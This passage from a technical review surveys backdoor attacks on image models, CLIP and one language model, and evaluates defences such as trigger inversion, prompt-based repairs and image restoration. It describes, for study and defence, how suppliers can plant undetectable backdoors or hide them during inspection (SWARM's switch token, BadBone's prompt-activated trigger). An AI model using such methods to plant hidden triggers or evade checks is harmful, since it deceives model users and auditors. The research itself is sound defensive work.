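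These experiments raised the loss, while GIC lowers it. Lowering the loss can add trigger evidence to pictures with the target label, but suppresses it in the rest. The results support the idea that trigger directions appear in the gradient, but they do not measure how much trigger evidence GIC adds.

### Repairs that raise the loss

Some repairs exploit the same gradients on purpose. They raise the loss to find harmful patterns, then train the model to give the correct label in spite of them. SAU and I-BAU both work in this general way, and so does Progressive Backdoor Erasing, the method that Mu and colleagues built on their observation. It has three steps:

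1. Create adversarial pictures with the backdoored model, keep each picture's original label and fine-tune the model on them.
2. Fine-tune the model again on the unaltered pictures to restore clean accuracy.
3. Compare the repaired and original models' scores on the training pictures. Keep the pictures whose scores changed least as the data for the next round.

A defender with separate clean data runs the first two steps once and skips the third. Without such data, the defender starts from random training pictures, some of them poisoned, and repeats all three steps.

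The toy model shows why the direction matters. For a picture of the other class with s = 0 and t = 0, raising the loss with an L2 step of 0.5 brings t to 0.47. When the model is then fine-tuned on that picture with its correct label, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on t is +0.43, so one update with a learning rate of 1 would cut the weight from 6 to 5.57.

Calibration does the opposite. The same step on the target-class picture also brings t to 0.47, but the picture keeps the target label, so fine-tuning would raise the weight on t from 6 to 6.02. A calibrated picture of the other class, where t is now negative, would raise it by another 0.01. The calibrated dataset faintly associates trigger evidence with the target label, which is the association the repair is supposed to break.

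The effect is small in this example because calibrated pictures already have a low loss. This is consistent with the tests by Wei and colleagues, in which the Blended ASR barely changed, though their result does not confirm the mechanism.

Raising the loss worked well in Mu and colleagues' own comparison. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, with 5 per cent clean data, ordinary fine-tuning gave an ACC of 87.53 per cent and an ASR of 11.31 per cent, while their method gave 93.98 and 0.93 per cent. Without separate clean data, their method gave 93.04 and 1.16 per cent. It did worse against BadNets, where the ASR without clean data was 11.30 per cent. The researchers explain that their filter missed some poisoned pictures, and that even a few can keep a visible trigger working.

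The version without separate clean data still needs the original training set, including the poisoned pictures, so it does not help someone who has only the finished model and auxiliary pictures from elsewhere.

### Looking for a trigger is much like learning a prompt

*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger by optimisation. A well-known method, Neural Cleanse, learns a pattern v and a mask m that sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the picture. Prompt learning usually fixes the mask in advance. Written side by side, the two problems are

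prompt learning: choose v to minimise the average of L(f(x + m·v), y)
trigger inversion: choose v and m to minimise the average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·v), k) + the size of m.

Here y is each picture's own label, and k is a class the defender suspects is the target. Neural Cleanse labels every picture k and repeats the search with each class as k.

Learning a visual prompt and inverting a trigger use nearly the same classification loss when every picture in the prompt's dataset has the label k. Both use gradients through the frozen model to find a pattern that makes the model predict k. However, a prompt for pictures of class k can strengthen features of the object already there, while trigger inversion usually starts from pictures of other classes and has to find a pattern that overrides the object.

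A low loss does not identify a backdoor, because an *adversarial patch* can make even a model that nobody has tampered with assign many pictures to a chosen class. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the sizes of the patterns it finds for each class. It marks the model as backdoored if one class needs an unusually small pattern, with an anomaly index above 2.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this is effectively a search for the smallest adversarial patch. They suggest that the method relies on an unstated assumption that planted triggers are small, while patches that fool ordinary models are large. The evidence of tampering comes from the size penalty and the comparison between classes, neither of which is part of the loss for an ordinary prompt.

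The assumption holds for some attacks. In Mu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse followed by a repair cut the attack success rate below 2 per cent for BadNets, Blended and SIG, but left it at about 99 per cent for Input-Aware and WaNet, whose changes vary from picture to picture. The method also left all five models with all-to-all backdoors unchanged, since no single pattern sends every picture to one class in those models.

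The method also misses triggers that occur in ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a language model to classify any film review containing the name "Ed Wood" as positive, so a reviewer could set off the backdoor without knowing it existed. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 91.4 to 91.3 per cent. It raised the share of reviews with the name that were classified as positive from 53 to 98 per cent.

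### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that triggers are indistinguishable from natural features unless the defender makes assumptions about the data or the attack. The paper supports this claim with examples rather than a formal impossibility proof.

In one example, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then moved the trained model's prediction towards "cat". The hats served as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is also a plausible picture with the right label. In another example, a model trained on ImageNet's unaltered tennis-ball pictures learned to respond so strongly to tennis balls that adding one to another picture could change the prediction to "tennis ball".

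The same ambiguity affects tests of finished models. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of TrojAI, a competition to detect backdoored models, up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models had natural features that worked much like planted triggers. These features led to many false alarms. A pattern reconstructed for the junco, a small bird, contained what looked like the bird's eyes and beak.

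Khaddaj and colleagues group earlier defences by the assumptions they make:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean pictures have separate internal features | An attacker who knows the defence can make their features overlap |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | A hat or another large natural-looking object does not fit |
| Learning from poisoned pictures does not improve accuracy on clean ones | Clean-label attacks can use pictures that also teach the ordinary task |
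| Features common in the clean data are enough for good accuracy | Real datasets also contain rare but useful features |

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training set. They define strength by what happens when one more training picture contains the feature. If g(k) is the average model output on pictures with the feature after training on k such pictures, the strength is

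g(k + 1) − g(k).

For example, suppose models trained with ten hat pictures favour the label "cat" on hat pictures by an average margin of 1.0, and models trained with eleven favour it by 1.3. The strength at ten is the difference, 0.3. A planted trigger should have a high strength at some number of poisoned pictures, because a model trained without any does not respond to the trigger and a model trained on all of them responds strongly.

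Measuring this for every possible feature would be impossible, so Khaddaj and colleagues use *datamodels*. A datamodel predicts a trained network's output on one picture by adding up a learned weight for each picture the network was trained on. They prove that a search over these weights finds exactly the poisoned pictures if the datamodels are accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than every other equally common feature by a margin that depends on the datamodels' error.

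The exact search is too slow, so the defence uses an approximate one and removes the most suspicious pictures. In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, models trained on the poisoned data classified 11 to 76 per cent of triggered pictures correctly. After removal and retraining, the figure was 83 to 85 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. These results measure correct predictions, so they show recovery more directly than a low attack success rate would.

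The assumption failed at first in one experiment with 5 per cent poisoning. Random halves of the training set contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made almost no difference, so the measured strength was near zero. A randomly chosen poisoned picture ranked above a randomly chosen clean one in strength only 60.9 per cent of the time, a measure called AUROC, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With random subsets of 30 per cent instead of half, the AUROC rose to 99.3 per cent.

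Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if an ordinary feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted one first. That makes sense for someone who wants a model that small additions cannot fool, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, because the defence could flag a harmless feature, such as a tennis ball, instead of the planted trigger.

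Their method also needs the training set and, in these experiments, 100,000 newly trained models for each setting. A frozen model comes from only one training run. Its loss on a picture shows how it responds to the hat now, but not how many training pictures caused that response or who added them.

### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

The examples of hats and tennis balls do not rule out a better test that would expose most deliberate attacks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) presents theoretical constructions that such a test could not expose. In these constructions, a malicious trainer produces a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Someone with a secret key can change any input slightly to make the model misclassify it, but people without the key cannot find the change.

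The result assumes an attacker who controls the training and keeps the key secret. It does not show that BadNets, WaNet or backdoors in general are undetectable. Checking that the supplier ran the stated training algorithm would not rule out a backdoor, because the attacker can hide one in the random numbers that the algorithm uses.

The necessary change is also much smaller than ordinary adversarial examples need in the same analysis. For an input with d values, its size is about d^ε for some small ε, compared with about √d. If ε = 0.1 and we ignore constant factors, a picture with 3,072 values would need a change of size 2.2 instead of 55. A norm bound loose enough for ordinary corrections could easily allow a change that small.

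If training g through the backdoored model reliably found the trigger, while training it through an honest model did not, comparing the two outcomes would detect the backdoor, which contradicts the guarantee. So a defender without the key cannot rely on the loss to expose or remove such a trigger. Ordinary training should not find it by accident either, because the unusually sharp fall in the loss would reveal it.

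The common attacks that Mu and colleagues studied leave traces in the gradient. These traces help a defender look for the backdoor, but they can also lead calibration towards the trigger.

### Backdoors that involve prompts

The transformation can contain a backdoor even when the frozen model is clean. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) considers a user who sends labelled pictures to a service and receives a visual prompt in return. In the paper's attack, BadVisualPrompt, the service is malicious and returns a backdoored prompt. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, such a prompt had a clean accuracy of 54.75 per cent, against 54.99 per cent for a prompt without a backdoor, and an attack success rate of 99.94 per cent.

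*Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies a malicious cloud provider that runs both the model and its token prompts. The paper's attack, SWARM, adds a "switch" token that the provider can attach or remove. With the token removed, average accuracy over 17 datasets is 60.8 per cent on triggered pictures and 61.5 per cent on clean ones. With it attached, the average attack success rate is 97.9 per cent, and clean accuracy is still 60.0 per cent. A user may therefore test the service with the token removed and later receive predictions made with it attached.

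*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat closest to this report's main subject. A supplier provides a frozen model, or backbone, that contains a backdoor, and the victim trains a visual prompt for it on clean data. BadBone's backdoor activates only when both a learned prompt and the trigger are present.

Before prompt training, the trigger had no measurable effect on the backdoored ResNet-18's ImageNet predictions. The model assigned 0.10 per cent of triggered pictures to the class used for the test, which is the chance rate for 1,000 classes. With a prompt learned on CIFAR-10, a backdoored ResNet-50 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.66 per cent, compared with 12.44 per cent for a clean model with its own prompt. Training the prompt made the backdoor usable, even though the victim used correct labels and an ordinary loss and the prompt worked well on clean pictures.

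Prompts were also unusually effective on the backdoored model, which reached 91.04 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 51.58 for the clean model, because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. A user comparing suppliers might well prefer the backdoored model. But its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 76.15 to 72.03 per cent, so a user who knew the original figure could have noticed a problem.

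The attack also requires the supplier to know roughly what the victim's task is, and the victim should use the label mapping that the supplier recommends. When Yang, Wen and colleagues prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and then tested prompts for CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 79.26 per cent, but clean accuracy was only 11.50 per cent, which few users would accept. Replacing the prompt's frame with a patch in a fixed place offered less protection, leaving the ASR at 97.28 per cent.

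The table lists the main defences tested against the three attacks. Some inspect a model or prompt, some check individual inputs, and others try to remove the backdoor.

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BadVisualPrompt | Neural Cleanse | Missed many backdoored prompts on three models and raised many false alarms on CLIP |
| BadVisualPrompt | MNTD, a detector trained on examples | AUROC of 99.5 to 100 per cent |
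| BadVisualPrompt | A network that inspects the prompt's pixels | Classified every tested prompt correctly |
| BadVisualPrompt | SentiNet, which looks for small decisive areas | Missed up to 35.2 per cent of triggered inputs |
| BadVisualPrompt | STRIP, which checks whether predictions survive large changes | Missed at most 1.35 per cent, but 87.2 per cent with a weaker attack |
| BadVisualPrompt | Fine-Pruning, applied to the prompt's pixels | Lowered clean accuracy along with ASR on three of four models |
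| BadVisualPrompt | DAPAS, a network that removes noise | ASR below 5 per cent, but clean accuracy 38 to 52 points lower |
| SWARM | Scale-Up, which brightens inputs and compares predictions | Average AUROC of 49 per cent, no better than guessing |
| SWARM | TeCo, which compares responses to different corruptions | Usually did worse than against four older attacks |
| SWARM | NAD and I-BAU, applied to the prompt | ASR stayed above 96 per cent |
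| BadBone | Neural Cleanse and ABS, which reconstruct triggers | Missed all six models |
| BadBone | MNTD | Flagged both Big Transfer models but generally missed the four ResNets |
| BadBone | NAD | ASR was 99.1 per cent after repair on ResNet-50 |
| BadBone | CLP, a repair method | Removed the attack but cut clean accuracy from 77.5 to 52.1 per cent |
| BadBone | D-BR, a repair method | Left the backdoor and cut clean accuracy to 13.9 per cent |

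Neural Cleanse could correctly flag a backdoored model without finding its trigger. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the anomaly index was 3.73, above the threshold, but the reconstructed pattern was in the wrong place. In another, Neural Cleanse located the trigger, but the index was 1.82, too low to flag the model. This kind of mismatch occurred about half the time.

The two trained detectors did much better against BadVisualPrompt, but needed about 60 example prompts for stable results. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical for users who pay a service because they lack the resources to train even one prompt. A platform that hosts prompts for many users could more easily obtain that many examples. The tests used prompts made with the same general attack, so they do not show how well the detectors would find prompts made with a different attack.

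Yang, Bai and colleagues ran detectors against SWARM with the switch token removed, then measured the attack with it attached. Without the token, the trigger had little effect on predictions, so an input detector had little to find. The experiment shows that a dishonest provider can pass an inspection by changing the service afterwards. It is weaker evidence about whether the detectors would recognise the backdoor while it was active.

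In BadBone, Yang, Wen and colleagues gave the detectors the model together with its learned prompt, and most still missed the backdoor. Inspecting only the backbone before the prompt was trained would have been even less informative, since the trigger had no visible effect at that stage. They suggest testing the model with the prompt alone, the trigger alone and both together, but a defender doesn't have the trigger and so can run only the first test.

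## Input-side methods that remove triggers, and what they require

A backdoored model's loss provides a strong training signal against a trigger only when the defender has triggered images with their true labels, which defenders rarely have. Methods that try to disable triggers without changing the model's weights therefore need another source of guidance. Some change what the model's labels mean, or move its internal features away from their original values. Others redraw each image with a separate image generator, or use known mathematical structure in the task. Each method requires clean data or access to the model, or lowers accuracy.

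### REFINE and shuffled labels

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trade-off in simpler defences, where a small change to a picture may leave the trigger working but a large one destroys features the model needs to recognise the object. For example, against BadNets on CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad, which shrinks each picture and pads its edges, lowered ACC from 91.24 to 84.51 per cent and still left an ASR of 13.37 per cent.

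REFINE eases this conflict by changing the meaning of the model's labels, so that a transformed picture no longer has to resemble its own class. Training takes four steps:

1. Choose a random one-to-one relabelling in which no class keeps its own label.
2. Run the frozen model on an unlabelled picture and use its prediction as the pseudo-label.
3. Pass the picture through a U-Net, run the frozen model on the result and relabel the scores.
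4. Update the U-Net to lower the cross-entropy with the pseudo-label plus a weighted contrastive loss.

After training, every new picture goes through the U-Net, then the frozen model, then the relabelling. In one of the paper's examples, the frozen model's "airplane" score becomes the final score for "cat", so the U-Net must turn each cat into something the frozen model classifies as an airplane. The transformed pictures are meaningless to a person, but those of the same class look alike. The contrastive loss encourages this similarity by treating pictures with the same pseudo-label as matching pairs.

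Without the shuffle, a U-Net that returned every picture unchanged would already have a low loss, because the pseudo-labels are the model's own predictions for those pictures. Training would then not push the U-Net to disturb a trigger. With the shuffle, the model might give the required class a probability of only 0.001 on an unchanged picture, for a loss of 6.9, so the U-Net has to change every picture substantially.

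Chen, Shao and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10. The seven attacks they used include PhysicalBA, a patch attack that simulates physical changes to the picture during training, and BATT, whose trigger is a rotation. They also include LC, a clean-label patch attack, and Adaptive-Patch, which makes the features of triggered and clean pictures harder to tell apart. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

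| Attack | Without the shuffle | Without the contrastive loss | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 70.76 | 1.43 | 0.68 |
| Blended | 75.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| WaNet | 99.53 | 1.45 | 0.88 |
| PhysicalBA | 1.60 | 1.97 | 1.36 |
| BATT | 72.46 | 5.87 | 1.97 |
| LC | 69.15 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 62.94 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Without the shuffle, the U-Net disabled only PhysicalBA, an exception the paper does not explain. The contrastive loss mainly improved clean accuracy, raising the average from 89.2 to 90.7 per cent.

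The form of the transformation also matters. A learned frame like that of Elsayed and colleagues leaves a trigger inside the picture largely intact. When such a frame replaced the U-Net, ACC fell to about 75 per cent and WaNet's ASR was 25.76 per cent.

In the main tests, which included CIFAR-10 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, ASR with REFINE was at most 2.71 per cent. ACC fell by up to 2.95 points on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet subset, ACC rose in three of the seven tests and fell in the other four, by up to 4.53 points, although the paper describes it as improving.

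### A low ASR can hide a working trigger

Shuffling the labels makes ASR harder to interpret. Suppose the attacker's target is "airplane" and the trigger passes through the U-Net intact. The frozen model predicts "airplane", and the relabelling changes this to "cat". ASR usually counts only final labels that match the original target, so it excludes this result even though the trigger still controls the prediction. The same problem arises for any target because every class gets a new label.

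The relabelling alone could therefore account for part of the fall in ASR between the first and last columns of the table. Accuracy on triggered pictures would show how much, but Chen, Shao and colleagues do not report it. They show that, for one class under BadNets, the features of clean and triggered pictures overlap after the transformation, which suggests that the U-Net disrupted that trigger.

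One of their WaNet results is harder to explain by successful removal. In a test with limited access to the model, ACC after the defence was 87.44 per cent and ASR was 0.04 per cent. If the model's ordinary mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong labels, they alone would give an ASR of about 1.4 per cent. Mistakes are rarely spread evenly, so the low ASR does not prove that the trigger survived, but a surviving trigger that sends most pictures to a label other than the target would produce such a figure.

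### The data REFINE needs, and a simpler alternative

REFINE needs no true labels, but it needs many benign images from the same distribution as the model's training data. If triggered images got into this set, their pseudo-labels would be the target class, and training would teach the U-Net to preserve the attacker's intended prediction.

In tests against BadNets, ACC was 91.20 per cent with the U-Net trained on all of CIFAR-10's training set and 83.93 per cent with it trained on a fifth. In a separate test with a tenth, ACC fell from 91.18 per cent before the defence to 78.02 per cent. ASR stayed below 3 per cent in all three tests. Even a tenth of the training set is 5,000 images, twice the size of the auxiliary set used to test Guided Input Calibration.

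The defence also worked with pictures from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, giving an ACC of 88.39 per cent and an ASR of 1.40 per cent. However, CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 pictures with downsized ImageNet photographs, so this may be an easy test of whether the defence works with unfamiliar data.

Training the U-Net normally requires gradients through the suspect model. If the defender can obtain only the model's output probabilities, Chen, Shao and colleagues first train a *surrogate*, a second model that imitates those probabilities on the unlabelled pictures. They then train the U-Net through the surrogate and put the trained U-Net in front of the suspect model.

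The results suggest that a defender with this much benign data could often use the surrogate in place of the whole defence. For six of the seven attacks, the surrogate alone had an ASR between 1.11 and 4.30 per cent and a higher ACC than the original model with REFINE. Against BadNets, for example, the surrogate's ACC was 91.20 per cent, compared with 88.17 per cent for the original model with REFINE.

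WaNet was the exception. Its surrogate had an attack success rate of 99.84 per cent, so training it on clean images had copied the backdoor. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect with their label-only attack.

### An adaptive attack and a theorem

Chen, Shao and colleagues also tested REFINE against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker fine-tunes the backdoored model with a simulated U-Net and a random relabelling, adding REFINE's loss to the usual backdoor loss. On CIFAR-10, REFINE still reduced ASR from 100 to 0.98 per cent, with an ACC of 83.05 per cent. The attack had lowered the model's ACC to 84.53 per cent, compared with 91.74 per cent for an ordinary backdoored model.

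The researchers attribute REFINE's resistance to this attack to the defender's freedom to choose a new U-Net and relabelling. Ten classes allow 1,334,961 relabellings in which no class keeps its label. But REFINE's loss, as they define it, uses only benign pictures. An attacker who adds this loss to training makes the model easier to adapt on clean inputs, but does not directly reward a trigger that survives the transformation. A stronger attack would train the trigger against many simulated U-Nets and relabellings. The tests by Croce and colleagues showed how much a defence's measured strength can fall when the attack targets the complete system.

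REFINE's design also rests on a theorem about how far a transformation can change the model's output:

average of ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ 2α√K × W₁

F(x) is the list of probabilities for the original picture, x′ is the transformed picture and K is the number of classes. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that the features of the original pictures must move to match those of the transformed ones. The factor α is at least 1 and depends on how closely x′ is tied to x.

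Chen, Shao and colleagues conclude that a defence should move the features further, which raises the upper limit on how much the output can change. But a higher limit does not guarantee a large change. The features could move a long way while the model still predicted the target class.

The limit also soon becomes uninformative. Two lists of probabilities can differ by at most √2, or about 1.41, and with ten classes and α = 1, the right-hand side exceeds that maximum once W₁ exceeds 0.22.

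The theorem is also false as stated. One counterexample is a transformation that swaps two equally common pictures, a cat and a dog. The distribution of features is the same before and after, so W₁ is zero and the theorem implies that the output cannot change. But if the model is 99 per cent confident about each picture, the output probabilities for each move by a Euclidean distance of 1.39. The error in the proof is to treat the two classes whose probabilities change most for one pair of pictures as the same two classes for every pair. This matters for REFINE because its shuffle calls for this kind of exchange between classes.

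The defence is supported only by experiments. According to the paper's appendix, it has no theoretical guarantee, and a more advanced attack might get around it.

### Repelling a backdoored model's features

*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) presents RVPT, which defends CLIP with token prompts. RVPT does not change the pixels or the original weights, but the defender must be able to insert learned vectors into the model's internal layers every time it runs.

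The backdoors were created by fine-tuning CLIP on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. The hardest attack to remove was BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger against CLIP's image and text features. Its attack success rate on ImageNet was 99.83 per cent, with "banana" as the target.

Ordinary prompt training on clean pictures barely weakened this backdoor. The attack success rate afterwards was 96.66 per cent according to Zhang's slides on the paper, and 98.14 per cent according to the paper. According to the slides, prompt training cannot learn to remove trigger features because clean pictures contain none.

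RVPT therefore tries to discard everything that the labelled task does not need. Its loss is

cross-entropy + α × average cosine similarity between the new and original features,

where the average runs over the prompted layers and α is 2. The cross-entropy keeps features that help with classification, while the second term, the *repelling loss*, pushes the rest away from their original values.

Suppose a picture's features are (0.6, 0.8) and only the first number helps to identify the class. Changing them to (0.6, −0.8) lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to −0.28 without affecting the classification. But the second number still holds the same information with the opposite sign, so reaching a low similarity through this loss does not prove that the model has stopped responding to the trigger.

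In practice, the response was much weaker. The table gives results on ImageNet after training with 16 labelled pictures per class, or 16,000 in total. ISSBA generates a separate trigger for each picture, and TrojVQA puts triggers in both the picture and the text.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | ACC before | ACC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.69 | 0.05 | 63.04 | 62.76 |
| Blended | 98.52 | 0.02 | 62.64 | 62.36 |
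| ISSBA | 60.01 | 0.01 | 61.72 | 61.92 |
| WaNet | 87.18 | 0.03 | 62.42 | 62.48 |
| TrojVQA | 99.75 | 0.11 | 62.81 | 62.63 |
| BadCLIP | 99.83 | 2.76 | 61.33 | 61.81 |

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on triggered pictures, which REFINE's tests did not. With BadCLIP's trigger present, the repaired model classified 53.90 per cent correctly, close to a clean CLIP's 55.34 per cent. CleanCLIP, an earlier defence that fine-tunes the whole model, reached 4.25 per cent, and a linear probe reached 5.64 per cent.

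One picture per class was enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero for BadNets and Blended, but it took eight per class to bring it below 5 per cent for BadCLIP. The defender does not need pictures of the target class. BadCLIP's ASR was 3.39 per cent when the target class, banana, was left out of the training data.

The repelling loss also helped without prompts. Fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet left an ASR of 10.09 per cent, and adding the repelling loss reduced it to zero. When a general collection of captioned pictures replaced ImageNet, ASR fell from 92.50 to only 18.23 per cent. The labelled data must therefore represent the task well enough to indicate which features to keep.

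Discarding features lowers accuracy when the type of image changes. With BadCLIP, the prompted model's accuracy fell from 30.80 to 16.84 per cent on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, and from 65.49 to 57.37 per cent on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renderings. The attack success rate was 12.84 per cent on ImageNet-A and 6.75 per cent on ImageNet-R, both higher than on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

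RVPT reduces the model's response to triggers planted earlier, but it gives no protection against ordinary adversarial attacks, which make small, optimised changes to the input. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the model's accuracy was 4.10 per cent with the prompts and 4.37 per cent without them. The published tests do not include a backdoor designed to survive the repelling loss, and the researchers warn that new attack strategies may defeat the method.

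Training takes about 45 minutes on ImageNet and learns 340,000 parameters, equal to 0.27 per cent of CLIP's parameter count. CleanCLIP took almost four hours and used 250,000 captioned images.

### Restoring a picture with an outside model

A restoration method damages or hides parts of a picture, then fills them in with a separately trained generator, without using the suspect model's loss as a guide. If the trigger was absent from the generator's training data, the generator should be unlikely to redraw it.

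Two methods from 2023 are often used for comparison. BDMAE hides parts of the picture and restores them with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing areas. It looks for the trigger by comparing the restored pictures with the original and checking whether the suspect model gives them the same label. It then replaces the suspicious areas. ZIP (zero-shot image purification, unrelated to the prompt-training method of the same name) blurs the whole picture and restores it with a diffusion model.

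The table gives their ASR on CIFAR-10 from tests by Chen, Shao and colleagues and by Yu, Meerza and colleagues (*SemPurify*, 2026). Both groups used a Hello Kitty picture at a blending ratio of 0.1 for the Blended trigger.

| Attack | BDMAE, Chen, Shao and colleagues | BDMAE, Yu and colleagues | ZIP, Chen, Shao and colleagues | ZIP, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.18 | 0.66 | 19.06 | 0.90 |
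| PhysicalBA | 3.76 | 16.14 | 25.24 | 0.80 |
| Blended | 84.80 | 97.00 | 3.72 | 1.23 |
| WaNet | 99.92 | 57.27 | 7.58 | 9.12 |

BDMAE works well against small patches but poorly against triggers that spread over the picture, which leave it no distinct area to replace. ZIP's blur disrupts many faint patterns but also lowers accuracy. ZIP failed badly in some tests by Chen, Shao and colleagues, leaving an ASR of 92.98 per cent for Blended on ImageNet and 98.89 per cent for BATT on CIFAR-10. BATT can use a rotation as its trigger, and blurring and restoring the picture does not undo the rotation.

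Results for the same method also vary a lot between papers. The two groups used different networks, patch sizes and shares of poisoned data. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports 23.66 per cent for ZIP against PhysicalBA, close to the higher of the two figures above.

### SemPurify's descriptions of the picture

SemPurify tries to keep more of the picture's content during restoration. It processes each picture in three stages:

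1. A tagging model called RAM extracts tags, such as "church" and "cloudy", and a more detailed list of features.
2. A simple operation such as blurring disrupts possible triggers.
3. An image generator based on Stable Diffusion restores the picture, guided by the blurred image, the tags and the features.

The method uses nothing from the suspect model, not even its predictions, and needs no clean pictures from the task. But the defender must trust a separate tagging model and image generator. The table gives average percentages over the same five attacks on each dataset. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

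| Dataset | ACC before | ACC after | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5 | 86.3 | 99.9 | 1.2 | 85.0 |
| German traffic signs | 98.1 | 90.8 | 99.8 | 2.4 | 85.8 |
| Imagenette | 86.0 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 3.2 | 82.6 |

The method recovered correct predictions for most triggered pictures, but it greatly reduced ACC on traffic signs. With the WaNet model, ACC fell from 98.13 to 81.64 per cent. Recognising a sign may depend on small details that the blur removes and the generator restores incorrectly.

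The two kinds of guidance have different risks. On Imagenette with BadNets, using only the tags gave an ASR of 0.16 per cent and an ACC of 68.84 per cent, compared with 1.07 per cent and 83.21 per cent using only the detailed features. The features describe the picture more completely, but RAM extracts them before the blur, so they may also describe the trigger.

Adding tags to features helped most when the trigger was a blended cartoon, raising ACC from 73.42 per cent with features alone to 79.36. For WaNet, the paper gives conflicting figures for the percentage of triggered pictures classified correctly with both kinds of guidance, 76.91 in the ablation and 82.34 in the main results. Features alone give 82.70 in the ablation, so it is unclear whether adding tags helps against that attack.

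SemPurify also lowered the ASR of a backdoored CLIP from 98.30 to 0.20 per cent on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and from 99.30 to 3.20 per cent on photographs of pets. These tests used a different attack from the one Zhang and colleagues tested, although both are called BadCLIP.

A trigger that is part of the picture's meaning is harder to remove. If the trigger is a hat, as in the example from Khaddaj and colleagues, a good tagging model will tag the hat and a good restoration will preserve it. SemPurify's tests with blended cartoons do not show whether it can remove such a trigger, because the cartoon is a faint layer over the picture rather than an object in the scene.

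SemPurify takes 0.51 seconds per picture on a data-centre GPU, and must process every picture because it does not identify which ones contain triggers. Yu and colleagues left REFINE out of their comparison because it requires clean data, so they provide no independent test of it.

### Removing one region at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM, is designed to repair only the part of the picture that contains the trigger. It divides the picture into regions with a segmentation model, excludes regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture, and fills in each remaining region in turn. If filling in a region changes the suspect model's label, TRIM marks that region as suspicious. It then fills in all the marked regions together and runs the model on the result to get a final prediction.

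TRIM needs only predicted labels, not gradients. But those labels come from the suspect model, and a changed label does not prove that a region contained a trigger, since filling in a bird's beak could also change the prediction. The limit on region size reduces this risk by protecting large objects.

On CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over five attacks from 97.94 to 3.77 per cent, while accuracy fell from 91.89 to 85.83 per cent. On ImageNet-10, the paper reports that average ASR fell from 78.45 to 5.06 per cent, while accuracy fell from 81.58 to 76.81 per cent. That ASR average includes one attack that had an ASR of only 10.46 per cent before any defence, about what chance would give with ten classes. Excluding that attack, average ASR fell from 95.5 to 4.8 per cent.

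This paper's comparison methods were ShrinkPad, ZIP and FLARE, so it does not re-test REFINE either. The worst reported result was against an input-aware attack, where ASR fell from 98.12 to 16.34 per cent.

The search can also fail when a picture contains two triggers. If either trigger alone is enough to produce the target label, filling in one leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM marks neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a version of this problem in which a strong trigger hides a weaker one. In their test with two separate triggers, however, ASR was only 3.45 per cent.

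TRIM saves time by storing its earlier decisions and reusing them for similar regions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy expect this to help with weaker triggers, because TRIM can recognise the strong one immediately in later pictures. Under TRIM's rules, however, a weak trigger that did not change the label the first time is stored as harmless, so TRIM may skip it in later pictures.

The stored decisions reduce the work. After 1,000 pictures, TRIM still had to fill in 10.23 per cent of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.66 per cent on ImageNet-10. High-quality restoration remains slow because one Stable Diffusion repair takes 5.87 seconds and an ImageNet-10 picture has about 50 candidate regions. A simpler filling method takes 0.02 seconds.

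### Using prompt training as a test

Prompt training can also help detect whether a model has a backdoor. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) introduced BProm, a detector that trains a visual prompt to adapt the suspect model to a second task. It needs only the model's outputs. BProm treats poor accuracy on the second task as a sign of a backdoor, on the theory that poisoning distorts the regions that classes occupy in the model's feature space, making it harder for a prompt to match the new task's classes to those regions.

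This uses information that ordinary prompt training discards. But prompts can also perform poorly on clean models, as Bahng and colleagues found with ordinary classifiers, so a low score is hard to interpret without results from comparable clean models.

A backdoored model can also be easier to prompt than a clean one, as in the BadBone tests. A detector based only on low accuracy would then rate the backdoored model as safer. Even correct detection doesn't remove the backdoor, so the defender must still reject or repair the model.

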